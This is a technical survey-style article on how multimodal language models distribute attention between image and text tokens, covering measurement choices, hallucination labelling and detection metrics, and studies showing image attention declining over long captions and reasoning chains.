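# Attention to the image in multimodal models: its shift toward text, and whether it shows what an answer rests on

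## Images, prompts and attention in a multimodal model

A multimodal language model takes images and text as input and writes text in reply. For example, it can caption a photograph or read a value from a chart. Inside the model, the image and the words form one sequence, and for each new word a mechanism called attention gives every earlier item in the sequence a weight. The weights on the image add up to a total between zero and one. Researchers track this total because these models often describe things that are not in the image, and a common explanation is that they attend too little to the image when they do so. Many studies also report that the total falls as a response grows longer.

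### From a picture to a sequence of tokens

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of some thousands of numbers. A picture must also be turned into vectors of that length, which most designs do in two steps. A vision encoder, a network already trained to process images, cuts the picture into small square patches and computes a vector for each. A projector then converts these vectors into the form the language model takes. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) built LLaVA this way in *Visual Instruction Tuning*. Its projector is a single learned matrix W, so the language model receives H = WZ, where Z is the encoder's output.

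Many attention studies use LLaVA's successor, LLaVA-1.5, which replaces the matrix with a small two-layer network. It takes pictures of 336 by 336 pixels. Its encoder turns each picture into a 24 by 24 grid of patches, as *Don't Ask the LLM* (2026) describes. The language model therefore receives 576 vectors, called image tokens, for each picture.

Newer models let the number of image tokens vary. *ResVision* (AllSpark Team, 2026) describes how Qwen3.8 starts with patches of 16 by 16 pixels, exchanges information between them through the encoder's own attention layers, and then merges each two-by-two block of patches into one image token. Each token covers 32 by 32 pixels, so a picture of 800 by 800 pixels becomes about 625 tokens. Because the patches exchange information before they are merged, a token also carries some information about its surroundings, which matters when interpreting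 a map of "where the model looked".

Two other recent designs depart further from LLaVA. Qwen3-VL also feeds features from three depths of the encoder directly into the first three layers of the language model, so the image enters at more than one point (Qwen Team, 2025, *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*). Gemma 4 sets the maximum number of image tokens at one of five values between 70 and 1,120 (Gemma Team, 2026, *Gemma 4 Technical Report*). Its 12-billion-parameter version has no vision encoder and instead uses one matrix multiplication to map raw patches of 48 by 48 pixels into the language model. Because the number of image tokens can vary sixteenfold, it is risky to compare attention figures across models, or even across settings of one model.

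Image tokens share the sequence with two kinds of text tokens. Prompt tokens are the text the model receives, which consists of the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the user's instruction. Generated tokens are the text the model has already written in its current response, including any reasoning before the answer. Only the generated tokens increase in number during a response.

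### Writing one token at a time

The language model is a decoder, which predicts the next token from everything before it. The sequence passes through a stack of layers, and an output layer turns the final vector at the last position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The program picks a token, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. A token's position in the response is its place in the order of generation.

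Researchers often use teacher forcing to get a model's internal states for a fixed text. They feed in the text and record, at each point, the states and the probability the model gives to the token that actually comes next. Liu and colleagues' training formula has the same structure, since it scores a given answer as the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the picture, the instruction and the answer so far. Teacher forcing lets researchers change the picture while keeping the caption constant, but the model might never have written the fixed text itself.

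### Attention weights and their fixed total

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the architecture behind these models, the transformer, and gave its central operation as

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

For each token, learned matrices produce three vectors, called the query, the key and the value. The model takes the dot product of the current token's query with the key of every token it may attend to, which gives one score per token. It divides each score by the square root of d, the length of a key, to keep the scores from getting too large. The softmax then raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, which gives positive weights that sum to one. The output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. A mask sets the scores of later tokens to minus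 infinity, so that no token can use text that comes after it.

The image attention share is the part of this total that falls on image tokens. The rest falls on text, so the image share falls when the text share rises. Suppose that, before the division, the image tokens contribute 40 and the text tokens 60. The image share is 0.4. The model then writes a few more sentences, whose tokens contribute another 100. If nothing else changes, the image share drops to 40 out of 200, or 0.2, even though the image tokens' scores are the same as before. Dilution is a fall in the image share caused only by added text.

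Each layer runs several attention operations in parallel, called heads, each with its own matrices. Vaswani and colleagues used eight heads per layer. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads produces 1,024 sets of weights for every token it writes, and each set sums to one. Any single figure for attention to the image is therefore an average over these sets or a selection from them. In most versions of Gemma 4, five out of six layers are local, which means that a token can attend only to a window of recent tokens. Once the response has outgrown that window, new tokens can't attend to the image in those layers, so its attention share there is zero.

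Each attention head independently adds its output to the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) uses this term for the running vector at each position, which is the token's initial vector plus everything the layers have added to it so far. The feed-forward networks, which process each position separately between the attention operations, also add their output to the stream. Information stays there unless a later layer removes it. If the image comes before the question, the question's tokens can take up image content in an early layer, and generated tokens can then get that content by attending to those text tokens.

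Elhage and colleagues also distinguish two things a head does. Its attention weights determine which tokens it draws from, while other matrices determine what it takes from them and how it adds this to the residual stream. If a token's value vector is close to zero, as with the tokens researchers call attention sinks, the head takes very little from it even when the attention weight is large.

All layers add to the same running vector, so one can apply the output layer to it early and see which words already score highest, a method called the logit lens. *Same Attention, Different Truths* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also applies it to image tokens, to find the word closest to the vector for an image patch. The method does not always give usable results. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) shows a model whose earlier layers yield nothing interpretable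 this way, and proposes a lens with additional training as a remedy.

### Hallucination, grounding and reliance

A photograph shows a kitchen with an oven, a sink and a refrigerator, and a model's caption lists all three but adds a microwave that isn't there. The word "microwave" is a hallucination, which means output that the image does not support. Wang and colleagues also use a microwave to illustrate errors that come from context. Kitchens often have microwaves, so a model trained on many descriptions of kitchens gives the word a high probability whatever the photograph shows, a tendency called its language prior.

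Grounding is the dependence of an output on the relevant content of the image. "Oven" is grounded if the model writes it because of the oven in the photograph. Reliance is broader. It is how much the output changes when an experimenter removes or alters an input or an internal pathway. Suppose that a photograph shows no microwave, but the model gives "microwave" a probability of 0.60 after "a refrigerator and a". The experimenter replaces the photograph with a grey rectangle and keeps the words fixed by teacher forcing. If the probability only falls to 0.55, the word hardly relied on the picture. If it falls to 0.05, the word relied heavily on the picture, perhaps on a cupboard door with a dark glass panel, but it is still a hallucination.

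Correct words can wrongly suggest that the model used the image. The model might have written "sink" for almost any kitchen, so a caption that is right about the sink doesn't show whether the model used the part of the photograph where the sink is. Accuracy and grounding therefore need separate tests.

### Labelling the errors

To study errors in bulk, researchers need a label for each object word, and most get it from one of two procedures. The older is CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues introduced in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018). It works on MSCOCO, a large collection of photographs with human captions and outlines of objects in 80 categories. A program makes the words of a generated caption singular, maps synonyms to the categories ("player" counts as "person") and avoids counting "hot dog" as a dog.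 It then compares the result with the objects that people outlined or mentioned in their own captions. Both sources are necessary because people leave objects out of captions, and the outlines have a category for dining tables but none for the coffee tables that people also call tables.

CHAIR yields two rates:

$$\text{CHAIR}_i=\frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}}\qquad \text{CHAIR}_s=\frac{\text{captions with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

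The kitchen caption names four objects, one of which is not in the image, so its CHAIR_i is 0.25 and it counts as one faulty caption in CHAIR_s. For work on attention, the label for each object matters more than the rates. *MetaToken* (2024), which trains a hallucination detector, uses CHAIR to label each true object 0 and each hallucinated object 1. Each label can be paired with the attention weights of the same word.

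In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) object that CHAIR scores change with the wording of the instruction and the length of the caption, and that its hand-made matching rules misclassify some words. Their alternative, POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), consists of yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a microwave in the image?" Half the questions concern objects that are present, so a model that always answers yes gets 50 percent right. The absent objects are chosen in three ways: at random, from the most frequent objects in the dataset, or, in the adversarial version, from those that most often occur with the objects in the picture. A microwave is a natural adversarial choice for the kitchen photograph.

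POPE is cleaner to score than CHAIR but covers less of the problem here. Its answer is a single word at the start of the response, so any error comes before the model has written much text, whereas CHAIR can detect errors late in a caption. In their standard forms, neither covers wrong colours, counts or positions.

### Scoring a warning signal

A detector might give every object word a suspicion score, such as one minus its image attention share. If each word is labeled as correct or an error, the detector is usually graded by AUROC or AUPRC. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random error scores above a random correct case. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value well below 0.5 means that errors tend to score lower than correct cases. AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall as the threshold for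 flagging a word changes. Precision is the proportion of flagged words that are errors, and recall is the proportion of errors that the detector flags. When errors are the positive class, guessing gives an AUPRC equal to the error rate, as the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains.

If a detector ranks ten object words by suspicion and the two hallucinated ones come second and fourth, there are 16 pairs of one error and one correct word. The second-ranked word is above seven of the eight correct ones and the fourth-ranked word is above six, so the AUROC is 13/16, or 0.81. A common way to compute the AUPRC is to average the precision at each error found, here 1/2 and 2/4, which gives 0.50. If each correct word were replaced with ten that score like it, errors would become rare, but the detector would separate them from correct words exactly as well as before.

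| | 2 errors, 8 correct | 2 errors, 80 correct |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| AUPRC | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| AUPRC from guessing | 0.20 | 0.02 |

Researchers disagree about whether to prefer AUROC or AUPRC. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, recommend precision and recall when the cases of interest are rare, because the ROC curve can make a detector with many false alarms look good. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) replies that AUROC means the same thing at any error rate, and that rarity alone does not make AUPRC the better measure. In the second column, about ten in eleven flags would be false, which is a serious problem for anyone who has to act on them. An AUPRC is almost meaningless without the error rate. *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection*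 (2026) points out that an AUPRC of 0.90 can be a random result when most cases are positive. It also warns that random scores can reach an AUROC of about 0.75 in a single lucky run.

### Three claims and the evidence each needs

Writing on image attention often conflates three claims: that attention shifts from the image to text, that this shift predicts errors, and that attention shows what the answer relies on. Any of them could be true without the others.

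Establishing the shift toward text requires measuring the share of attention given to the image at many token positions, over many responses, and stating which heads and layers were measured. It also requires calculating how much dilution alone would have lowered that share. If the share fell equally fast in correct and faulty captions, the shift would be real but would not help identify faulty captions.

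Testing whether attention to the image predicts errors requires words labelled as correct or hallucinated. In *When Looking Is Not Enough*, Cao, Zou and colleagues (2026) state the common view as a testable claim that, at the layer where the model settles on its next token, hallucinated words should come with low attention to the image and confident correct words with high attention. A detector based on this claim has to work on images not used to design it and outperform simpler signals, most obviously token position. If later words have both a lower image attention share and more errors, attention will predict errors even if it adds no information beyond token position.

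Even a detector that passed all these tests wouldn't show whether an answer relies on the image, because a signal can correlate with errors without causing them. Testing reliance requires an intervention, such as removing the photograph, painting out the oven, or blocking the path from image tokens to generated ones, to see whether the words change. Attention weights indicate reliance only if they match the size of those changes case by case. In the kitchen caption, low attention to the image at "microwave" is equally consistent with a model that has stopped using the photograph and one that extracted information about the whole room while processing the prompt.

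## Measuring how much attention goes to the image

To measure image attention, researchers record the attention weights for each generated token and label every position as image, system prompt, instruction or generated text. They then add up the weights in each group and average the sums over heads, layers and generated tokens. Each step involves choices that change the result, so two studies of the same model can report very different shares of attention to the image.

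### Recording the weights

For every generated token, each attention head produces a row of weights, one for each position so far. With 1,024 heads and 1,000 positions, that is about a million weights per token, or 2 megabytes at 16 bits each. The full matrices, which also include the rows of all earlier positions, take up 2 gigabytes. *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)* (Merlo, Takmaz and colleagues, 2025) keeps only the last row for each generated token.

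The model predicts each token from the position before it, so the attention weights used to predict "microwave" are in the row for the preceding "a". Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Devils in Middle Layers of Large Vision-Language Models*, define their measure on this row. With teacher forcing, the whole caption is in the sequence from the start, and it is easy to read the row for "microwave" by mistake. That row holds the weights used to predict the word after it.

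Most software doesn't keep the attention weights. FlashAttention and similar programs, known as fused kernels, compute attention in small blocks and never store the full matrix of weights. According to the documentation page *Attention backends*, Hugging Face's widely used software library defaults to PyTorch's built-in attention function. The "eager" setting selects a basic version that builds the matrix. Both perform the same computation, so switching mainly affects speed and memory.

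Eager attention can be only slightly slower than FlashAttention-2. *VisConf* (2026) replayed stored answers to 120 questions through Qwen2.5-VL-3B, once with each method. Eager attention took 0.99 times as long as FlashAttention-2 with 8 answers per question, 1.01 times with 16 and 1.18 times with 32.

Studies can also measure attention while keeping the fast kernel. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026), on robots that have to react in real time, describes saving the vectors that enter each attention module and recomputing the weights from the tokens of interest to the image, for one layer only. If a study needs only totals per layer, the kernel can add them up block by block as it runs, as *HAP* (2026) proposes. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) describes using standard attention where text attends to the image and FlashAttention for the rest.

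Some recent models have attention weights in only some of their layers. Qwen's model card for Qwen3.5-4B lists 32 layers, in eight blocks of three Gated DeltaNet layers followed by one attention layer. A Gated DeltaNet layer keeps a running summary of the sequence and updates it with every token, so it has no separate weight for each earlier token. The share of attention that goes to the image can therefore be measured only in this model's eight attention layers.

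In *Just MLPs*, Lei, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how much that leaves out. Erasing the image's contribution to the running summary in all 24 Gated DeltaNet layers lowered accuracy only a little. Stopping text from attending to the image in just two of the eight attention layers (11 and 15, counting from zero) lowered accuracy substantially on two benchmarks. Blocking the other six did much less damage. The measurable layers therefore seem to be the important ones in this model, but an average over all eight gives three quarters of the weight to the six that matter less. Averages for Gemma 4 have a similar problem, because its local layers contribute zeros once the image is outside their window.

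Outsiders can't take these measurements on closed models, because the developers don't release the parameters and the public interfaces don't return attention weights. Published figures come from open models such as LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, and closed models may not behave the same way.

### The visual attention ratio

Jiang and colleagues call the sum over image tokens, for one head in one layer, the visual attention ratio:

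$$\text{VAR}^{(\ell,h)}(y_k)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}A_k^{(\ell,h)}(i)$$

Here y_k is the k-th generated token, n is the number of image tokens, and A is the weight that head h in layer ℓ gives to image token i when the model predicts y_k. The formula gives the image attention share for a single head. The table shows a made-up row of weights for "microwave", with only four image tokens to keep it short.

| Group | Weights | Sum |
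|---|---|---|
| Start token | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Rest of the system prompt | 0.04, 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Image | 0.02, 0.10, 0.05, 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Instruction | 0.06, 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Generated text | 0.05, 0.07, 0.12 | 0.24 |

The visual attention ratio is 0.20. Real averages can be even lower. *Focus Matters* (2026) reports a mean of 0.089 across images for an unmodified model.

The start token, a marker at the beginning of every sequence in many models, is often an attention sink. Merlo and colleagues set its weight to zero and rescale the remaining weights to sum to one. In the example, this raises the image share from 0.20 to 0.20/0.60, or 0.33.

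Studies that leave the start token in usually count it as part of the prompt. *An Image is Worth 1/2 Tokens After Layer 2* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) divides the sequence into system prompt, image, instruction and output. In its tests of LLaVA-1.5-7B on 1,000 image-question pairs, the system prompt received 85 percent of all attention beyond the first two layers. The four groups cover the whole sequence, so this figure presumably includes the start token. *MINT* (2025) also reports that the system prompt gets the most attention, and that a sink appears suddenly in the third layer. Such figures don't show that the model attends mainly to the developer's instructions.

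Measurements should also separate attention to the system prompt from attention to the user's instruction, because a single "prompt" figure would combine two different patterns. *A-VL* (2024) reports that in LLaVA-1.5-7B, attention to the instruction drops sharply as the response grows, while attention to the system prompt and the image declines gradually.

A study also has to define which tokens belong to the image group. Merlo and colleagues analyse attention in LLaVA-OneVision, which encodes the full picture and then several enlarged crops of it. They count only the tokens of the full picture. Including the crops would give a larger image share from the same attention weights.

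### Averaging over heads, layers and words

The simplest summary averages over everything. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) defines the image's share for one generated token as

$$r_V=\frac{1}{LH}\sum_{\ell,h}\sum_{i\in V}A_t^{\ell,h}(i)$$

where L is the number of layers, H the number of heads in each, and V the set of image tokens. It defines the shares of the prompt and the generated text in the same way, and the three add up to one. *Examining Vision Language Models through Multi-dimensional Experiments with Vision and Text Features* (2025) takes the further step of averaging over all generated tokens, which gives a single number per response.

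An average over heads can hide large differences between them. If one head in ten puts 0.90 of its attention on the image and the other nine put 0.02 each, the mean is 0.108, the same as if all ten had put 0.108 there. In the first case, a small change in the one specialised head would matter a lot but barely change the mean.

If the start token is removed, the image's share also depends on whether the heads are averaged before or after the remaining attention is rescaled to sum to 1. Suppose one head gives 0.90 to the start token, 0.08 to the image and 0.02 to other text, while a second gives 0.10, 0.18 and 0.72. Averaging the heads first gives the image 0.13 out of the 0.50 that doesn't go to the start token, a share of 0.26. Rescaling each head first gives image shares of 0.80 and 0.20, which average 0.50. Merlo and colleagues average first, so a head that attends almost entirely to the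 start token has little effect on their result.

The choice of layers can reverse a comparison between models. Jiang and colleagues found high image attention in the first layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B but not in that of two other models, Shikra and MiniGPT-4. *Buried in Textual Debt* (2026) averages over heads within each layer and describes the image share as high in the first few layers and close to zero in deep ones. The task can change this pattern. *On the Limits of Token Reduction for Efficient Unified Vision Language Training* (2026) reports that in VILA-U, a model that can both interpret and generate images, attention to image tokens falls sharply with depth when the model interprets an image but stays high throughout when it generates one.

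Some studies sum attention to the image across layers instead of averaging it. Jiang and colleagues average it over heads, then sum over layers 5 to 18. They use the resulting score, which ranges from 0 to 14, to detect hallucinations. Comparing this score with an ordinary share of attention requires dividing it by 14.

The last choice is which words to include. Jiang and colleagues measure only the first token of each object word, since the rest of a word like "microwave" is easy to guess from it. Suppose a caption of 20 tokens has three single-token object words with an image share of 0.20 each and 17 other tokens with 0.08 each. The average is 0.20 over object words and 0.098 over all tokens. A caption with more of these other tokens would have a lower overall average even if the model attended to the image just as much at each object word.

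Responses of different lengths cause a related problem if the share of attention going to the image changes over the course of a response. *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025) kept only the first 250 tokens of each response before comparing image attention under different prompts.

### Total share and attention per token

Chen and colleagues also divide each group's total attention by its number of tokens. Image tokens made up 64 percent of their sequences on average. After the first two layers, the average system prompt token received 472 times as much attention as the average image token.

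Total attention and average attention per token can give opposite results. *Look on Demand* (2026) reports that in LLaVA-1.6-7B, which has many image tokens, the image gets more total attention than the text in the early layers, while the average text token gets more than the average image token. The result also depends heavily on which text is counted, as the example row shows. In the last column, values above 1 mean that the average text token receives more attention than the average image token.

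| Text included | Image share | Attention per text token ÷ per image token |
|---|---|---|
| All text | 0.20 | 2.00 |
| All text except the start token | 0.33 | 1.14 |
| Prompt only | 0.26 | 2.24 |
| Prompt only, except the start token | 0.56 | 0.80 |

The same row of weights can therefore be described as giving the image a fifth of the attention or more than half. In the last two lines, a single token determines whether text or image tokens receive more attention on average.

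*Balancing Efficiency and Efficacy* (2026) averages attention per token to correct for the unequal numbers of image and text tokens. This works for comparing the attention an image token gets with what a text token gets, but it is less suitable for judging whether the model uses the image. Most patches of a kitchen photograph show wall, floor or cupboard, so a model that attends to the right few patches will still have a low average over all of them. The image's total share of attention is a better measure of use, though it too only measures attention weights.

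### "When Language Overrules"

The most extensive study of attention per token is by Wu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *When Language Overrules*. They examine ten pairings of a model with a benchmark, covering images, video, audio, time series and graphs. Their main measure is the Modality Dominance Index, or MDI:

$$\text{MDI}=\frac{A_T/|T|}{A_O/|O|}$$

A_T is the total attention to text tokens in the input, and |T| is the number of those tokens. A_O and |O| are the same quantities for non-text tokens, such as image tokens. An MDI of 10 means that the average text token gets ten times the attention of the average non-text token. A second measure, the Attention Efficiency Index, divides text's share of attention by its share of the tokens. Both measures leave out the generated text. They average the attention weights over heads and layers, then rescale them so that the weights on the input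 tokens sum to one.

The measurement for Qwen2.5-VL-7B used MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of exam-style questions selected so that the text alone should not be enough to answer them. The inputs averaged 3,584 image tokens and 119 text tokens.

| Layers | Image share of input attention | Attention per text token | Attention per image token | MDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First two | 0.951 | 0.00060 | 0.00027 | 2.26 |
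| Middle two | 0.652 | 0.0038 | 0.00018 | 21.12 |
| Last two | 0.544 | 0.0050 | 0.00015 | 33.10 |

The MDI rises almost fifteenfold, yet image tokens still receive 54.4 percent of the input attention in the last two layers because there are thirty times as many of them as text tokens. Attention per image token falls by less than half, so most of the rise in the MDI comes from the text tokens, whose combined share grows from 5 to 46 percent. The measure excludes attention to the responses, which averaged 208 tokens, so the image's share of all attention must be below 54.4 percent.

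Wu and colleagues conclude that text dominance typically grows with depth. The MDI rises steadily in LLaVA-1.5-7B, from 1.91 to 8.07 to 15.63. In the 32- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL, however, it peaks in the middle layers, at 55 and 92 respectively, and drops to about 25 in the last two layers. The study's figures for Kimi-VL are inconsistent. The main table gives an MDI of 28.39 in the last two layers, but the per-token averages in the appendix imply about 2.8. In the appendix, Kimi-VL's image share also rises with depth, from 0.285 to 0.526.

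Wu and colleagues suggest that the imbalance arises because non-text inputs contain many redundant tokens, which spread attention thinly. They tested this by repeating the non-text tokens five and ten times. In the last two layers, the MDI rose from 1.16 to 6.73 and then 8.70 for an audio model, from 3.52 to 9.28 and then 16.25 for a time-series model, and from 0.20 to 0.69 and then 1.35 for a graph model. The graph model had favoured graph tokens, but it favoured text when they were repeated ten times.

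The softmax doesn't fully explain this result. Within a single head, extra tokens reduce every weight by the same factor, so the ratio between a text token's weight and a non-text token's weight wouldn't change if the scores stayed the same. The MDI can still rise when heads are averaged. A head that attends only to the audio divides the same total among ten times as many tokens, while a head that attends only to text is unaffected. The repetition may also change the scores themselves, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that it could disturb how the model handles positions.

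They also tested whether the questions on which the image gets little attention are the ones that don't need it. They divided MMMU-Pro questions into five equal groups by the MDI of LLaVA-1.5-7B and compared the model's accuracy with and without the image. In the group with the lowest MDI (0.7 to 1.8), accuracy was 15 percent with the image and 20 percent without it. In the group with the highest MDI (6.0 to 15.6), it was 30 percent with the image and 10 percent without it. The image helped most on the questions where image tokens received the least attention relative to text tokens.

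If the result holds, a high MDI does not reliably show that the model is ignoring the image, because the answers with high MDI depended on the image most. But the evidence is weak. It comes from one model and one benchmark, without error bars, and the reported accuracies are all multiples of 5 percent, which is consistent with groups of only 20 questions.

The length of the question could also produce the pattern. If text gets 60 percent of the attention and LLaVA-1.5's 576 image tokens get the rest, the MDI is 14.4 for a question of 60 tokens and 3.6 for one of 240, even though the image's share is 40 percent in both cases. Short questions may also contain less information, so more of it has to come from the image. Sorting by image share, or comparing only questions of similar length, would separate the two explanations.

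Wu and colleagues removed 90 percent of the image tokens from LLaVA-1.5-7B. When they kept the tokens that the vision encoder attends to most, the MDI in the last two layers fell from 15.63 to 3.46, and accuracy on MMMU-Pro hardly changed, from 33.23 to 33.70 percent. When they kept a random tenth, the MDI fell almost as far, to 3.49, but accuracy dropped to 30.29 percent. The MDI was therefore nearly the same for a useful selection of image tokens as for a worse one. Wu and colleagues describe the index as a diagnostic of how attention is distributed, not a causal measure of how much each kind of input matters.

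### What to report with a measurement

Studies are hard to compare, as the figures for LLaVA-1.5-7B show. In Chen and colleagues' data, the system prompt takes 85 percent of attention beyond the second layer, which leaves at most 15 percent for the image. Wu and colleagues report 40.5 percent for the image in the middle two layers and 28.4 percent in the last two. They exclude generated text, but that can't explain the gap, since it would raise the system prompt's share as well. The cause is unclear because the tasks and layers differ, and Wu and colleagues' algorithm has no step for the start token.

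A reader can interpret or repeat a measurement if the report states:

- the model and version, the image size, and the number of tokens in each group
- the prompt, and whether the model wrote freely or the researchers used teacher forcing
- which row of weights belongs to each word
- how the study treats the start token, the system prompt and any extra crops of the image
- whether the denominator includes generated text
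- which heads, layers and words it covers, and in what order it averages or sums them
- the total share alongside any figure per token
- the number of responses and the spread between them

Jiang and colleagues provide much of this. They name the model, the prompt and the 2,000 photographs, and state that the model always picked its most probable next token. They count 4,397 correct and 1,842 hallucinated object words. Their formula specifies the row, the heads and the layers, and includes all text in the denominator.

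## Showing that attention moves from the image to text

In studies of captions and of reasoning chains, the image's share of attention falls as a response gets longer. The findings are less consistent on which text receives that attention instead, and few of the studies test why the share falls. Added text lowers the image's share even if nothing else changes, so the decline alone doesn't show that the model relies less on the image.

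### Captions

In *IKOD*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2025) made the broadest measurement on captions. They had eight models describe 500 MSCOCO photographs and averaged the image attention share over all heads and layers for every generated token. To compare captions of different lengths, they divided each one into 20 equal parts. Between the first part and the last, the share fell by 53 to 80 percent in seven of the models, least in InternVL3 and most in LLaVA-OneVision. It fell by only 26 percent in InstructBLIP, which compresses the picture into 32 tokens. Caption length may explain some of these differences, since InternVL3's captions averaged 105 words and LLaVA-OneVision's 214.

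The fall occurs in most heads. Yang and colleagues compared the first fifth of the captions with the last fifth for each head in LLaVA-1.5, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3. The image share fell in 91.1 to 99.5 percent of heads, depending on the model.

They also labelled the object words with CHAIR. In all eight models, hallucinated objects came later than correct ones in the same caption, by 4.8 to 21.8 percent of the caption's length, and attention to the image was 0.1 to 9.7 percent lower at hallucinated objects. The second range is probably in percentage points, because average attention to the image across the models was 20.0 percent at correct objects and 17.8 percent at hallucinated ones.

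That gap is small compared with the variation among ordinary words. Over all words, the image share averaged 17.9 percent early in the captions and 13.8 percent late. A hallucinated object word had about as much image attention as the average early word, and more than the average late one. Hallucinated words also come later, so token position could account for part of the gap, and anyone building a detector has to check for this effect.

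### Reasoning chains

Reasoning models write intermediate steps before they answer, so their responses contain much more text. *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (Liu, Xu et al., 2025) compared eight such models with the Qwen2.5-VL models they were built from. The reasoning models hallucinated more on five visual perception benchmarks, at both 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. A reasoning model also gave less attention to the image than its non-reasoning counterpart, especially in deeper layers, and more to the instruction. This comparison can't separate the effect of longer text from that of the additional training.

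To change the length within one model, Liu, Xu and colleagues sorted its responses into long and short ones and averaged the hidden states (the running vectors) over the reasoning tokens of each group. The difference between the two averages gives a direction for every layer, which they add to the hidden states during generation:

$$d^{\ell}=S^{\ell}_{\text{long}}-S^{\ell}_{\text{short}},\qquad S^{\ell}_{\text{steered}}=S^{\ell}+\alpha d^{\ell}$$

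The steering strength α ranges from −0.15 to 0.15, and higher values make the model reason at greater length. Steering a model toward longer chains lowered attention to the image and raised attention to the instruction, particularly toward its end. However, this method does not isolate the effect of length, because the model computes its queries and keys from the hidden states, and adding a vector to those states can change attention directly, whatever the length of the chain.

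As the chains grew, accuracy typically rose and then declined, and tasks such as mathematics benefited from longer chains than perception tasks did. An empty reasoning section lowered accuracy on both kinds of task. If image attention already declines over the range of lengths where accuracy improves, the decline can't be harmful at every length.

Liu, Xu and colleagues summarise the trade-off in a measure they call RH-AUC. They test a model at several reasoning lengths, record its accuracy on reasoning questions (R) and on perception questions (H) at each, and rescale both to run from 0 to 1. After sorting the n results by R, they compute the area under the line that connects them:

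$$\text{RH-AUC}=\sum_{i=0}^{n-2}\frac{R_{i+1}-R_i}{2}\,(H_{i+1}+H_i)$$

Suppose a model scores 40, 50 and 48 percent on reasoning at short, medium and long lengths, and 60, 64 and 56 percent on perception. If the rescaling uses this model's own lowest and highest scores, the three points, sorted by reasoning score, are (0, 0.5), (0.8, 0) and (1, 1), and the area under the curve (RH-AUC) is 0.30. A second model that scored 20 points lower on everything would also get 0.30. The published RH-AUCs for nine models range from 0.46 to 0.63. ThinkLite-VL-7B has the highest perception accuracy of the nine, 63.3 percent, but an RH-AUC of only 0.52. The measure doesn't use attention weights, so it shows how accuracy varies with length but not why.

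Several studies from 2026 track attention token by token through a reasoning chain and find that the image's share declines. Sammani and Deligiannis (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning*, tested eight models with 2 to 38 billion parameters on four visual reasoning benchmarks. Averaged over heads and layers, the image's share of attention peaked within the first few tens of tokens and then declined steadily. The share going to generated text rose sharply over the same tokens and kept rising. *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports the same pattern on WeMath, a mathematics benchmark. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Look Light, Think Heavy*, found it in Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking on mathematical and logical problems, and *RAVE* (2026) describes a steady decline in the image's share, visible across the layers of both models it examines.

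Sammani and Deligiannis also tracked the highest image share of any single head at each token. This maximum fell along with the average, so at later tokens even the head most focused on the image attended to it less. They found higher maxima in larger models and suggest that larger models depend more on the image. But larger models usually have more heads, which by itself tends to raise the maximum.

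The lowest figure comes from Ma, Suo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models*. They worked mainly with R1-Onevision-7B, which marks where its reasoning ends and its answer begins, and measured attention from the answer only. Less than 0.04 of that attention went to the image, and far more went to the reasoning text. The rate of hallucination in a response's reasoning also had a correlation above 0.96 with the rate in its answer.

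An answer with so little direct attention to the image can still be right about it, because the reasoning text may already describe the image. *Seeing Through the Chain* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that answers almost never contained hallucinations when the reasoning chain had none, but most did when the chain had them. The answer may depend more on what the model wrote in its reasoning than on how much the answer attends to the image.

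### Which text gains

Attention that shifts away from the image can go to the instruction or to the text the model has written. More attention to the instruction might mean that the model follows the wording of the question and neglects the image. But one would expect more attention to generated text in any long response.

| Study | What it compares | Text that gained |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Early and late parts of captions | Text as a whole |
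| Liu, Xu and colleagues | Reasoning and non-reasoning models, normal and longer chains | Instruction |
| Sammani and Deligiannis | Early and late tokens in a chain | Generated text |
| *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models* | Early and late tokens in a chain | Generated text |
| Jin and colleagues | Early and late tokens in a chain | Generated text |
| *RAVE* | Early and late tokens in an answer | Generated text |
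| Ma, Suo and colleagues | Image and reasoning text, as seen from the answer | Generated text, with the prompt left out |
| Fang and colleagues | Reasoning and non-reasoning models on 300 MSCOCO samples | Text as a whole |

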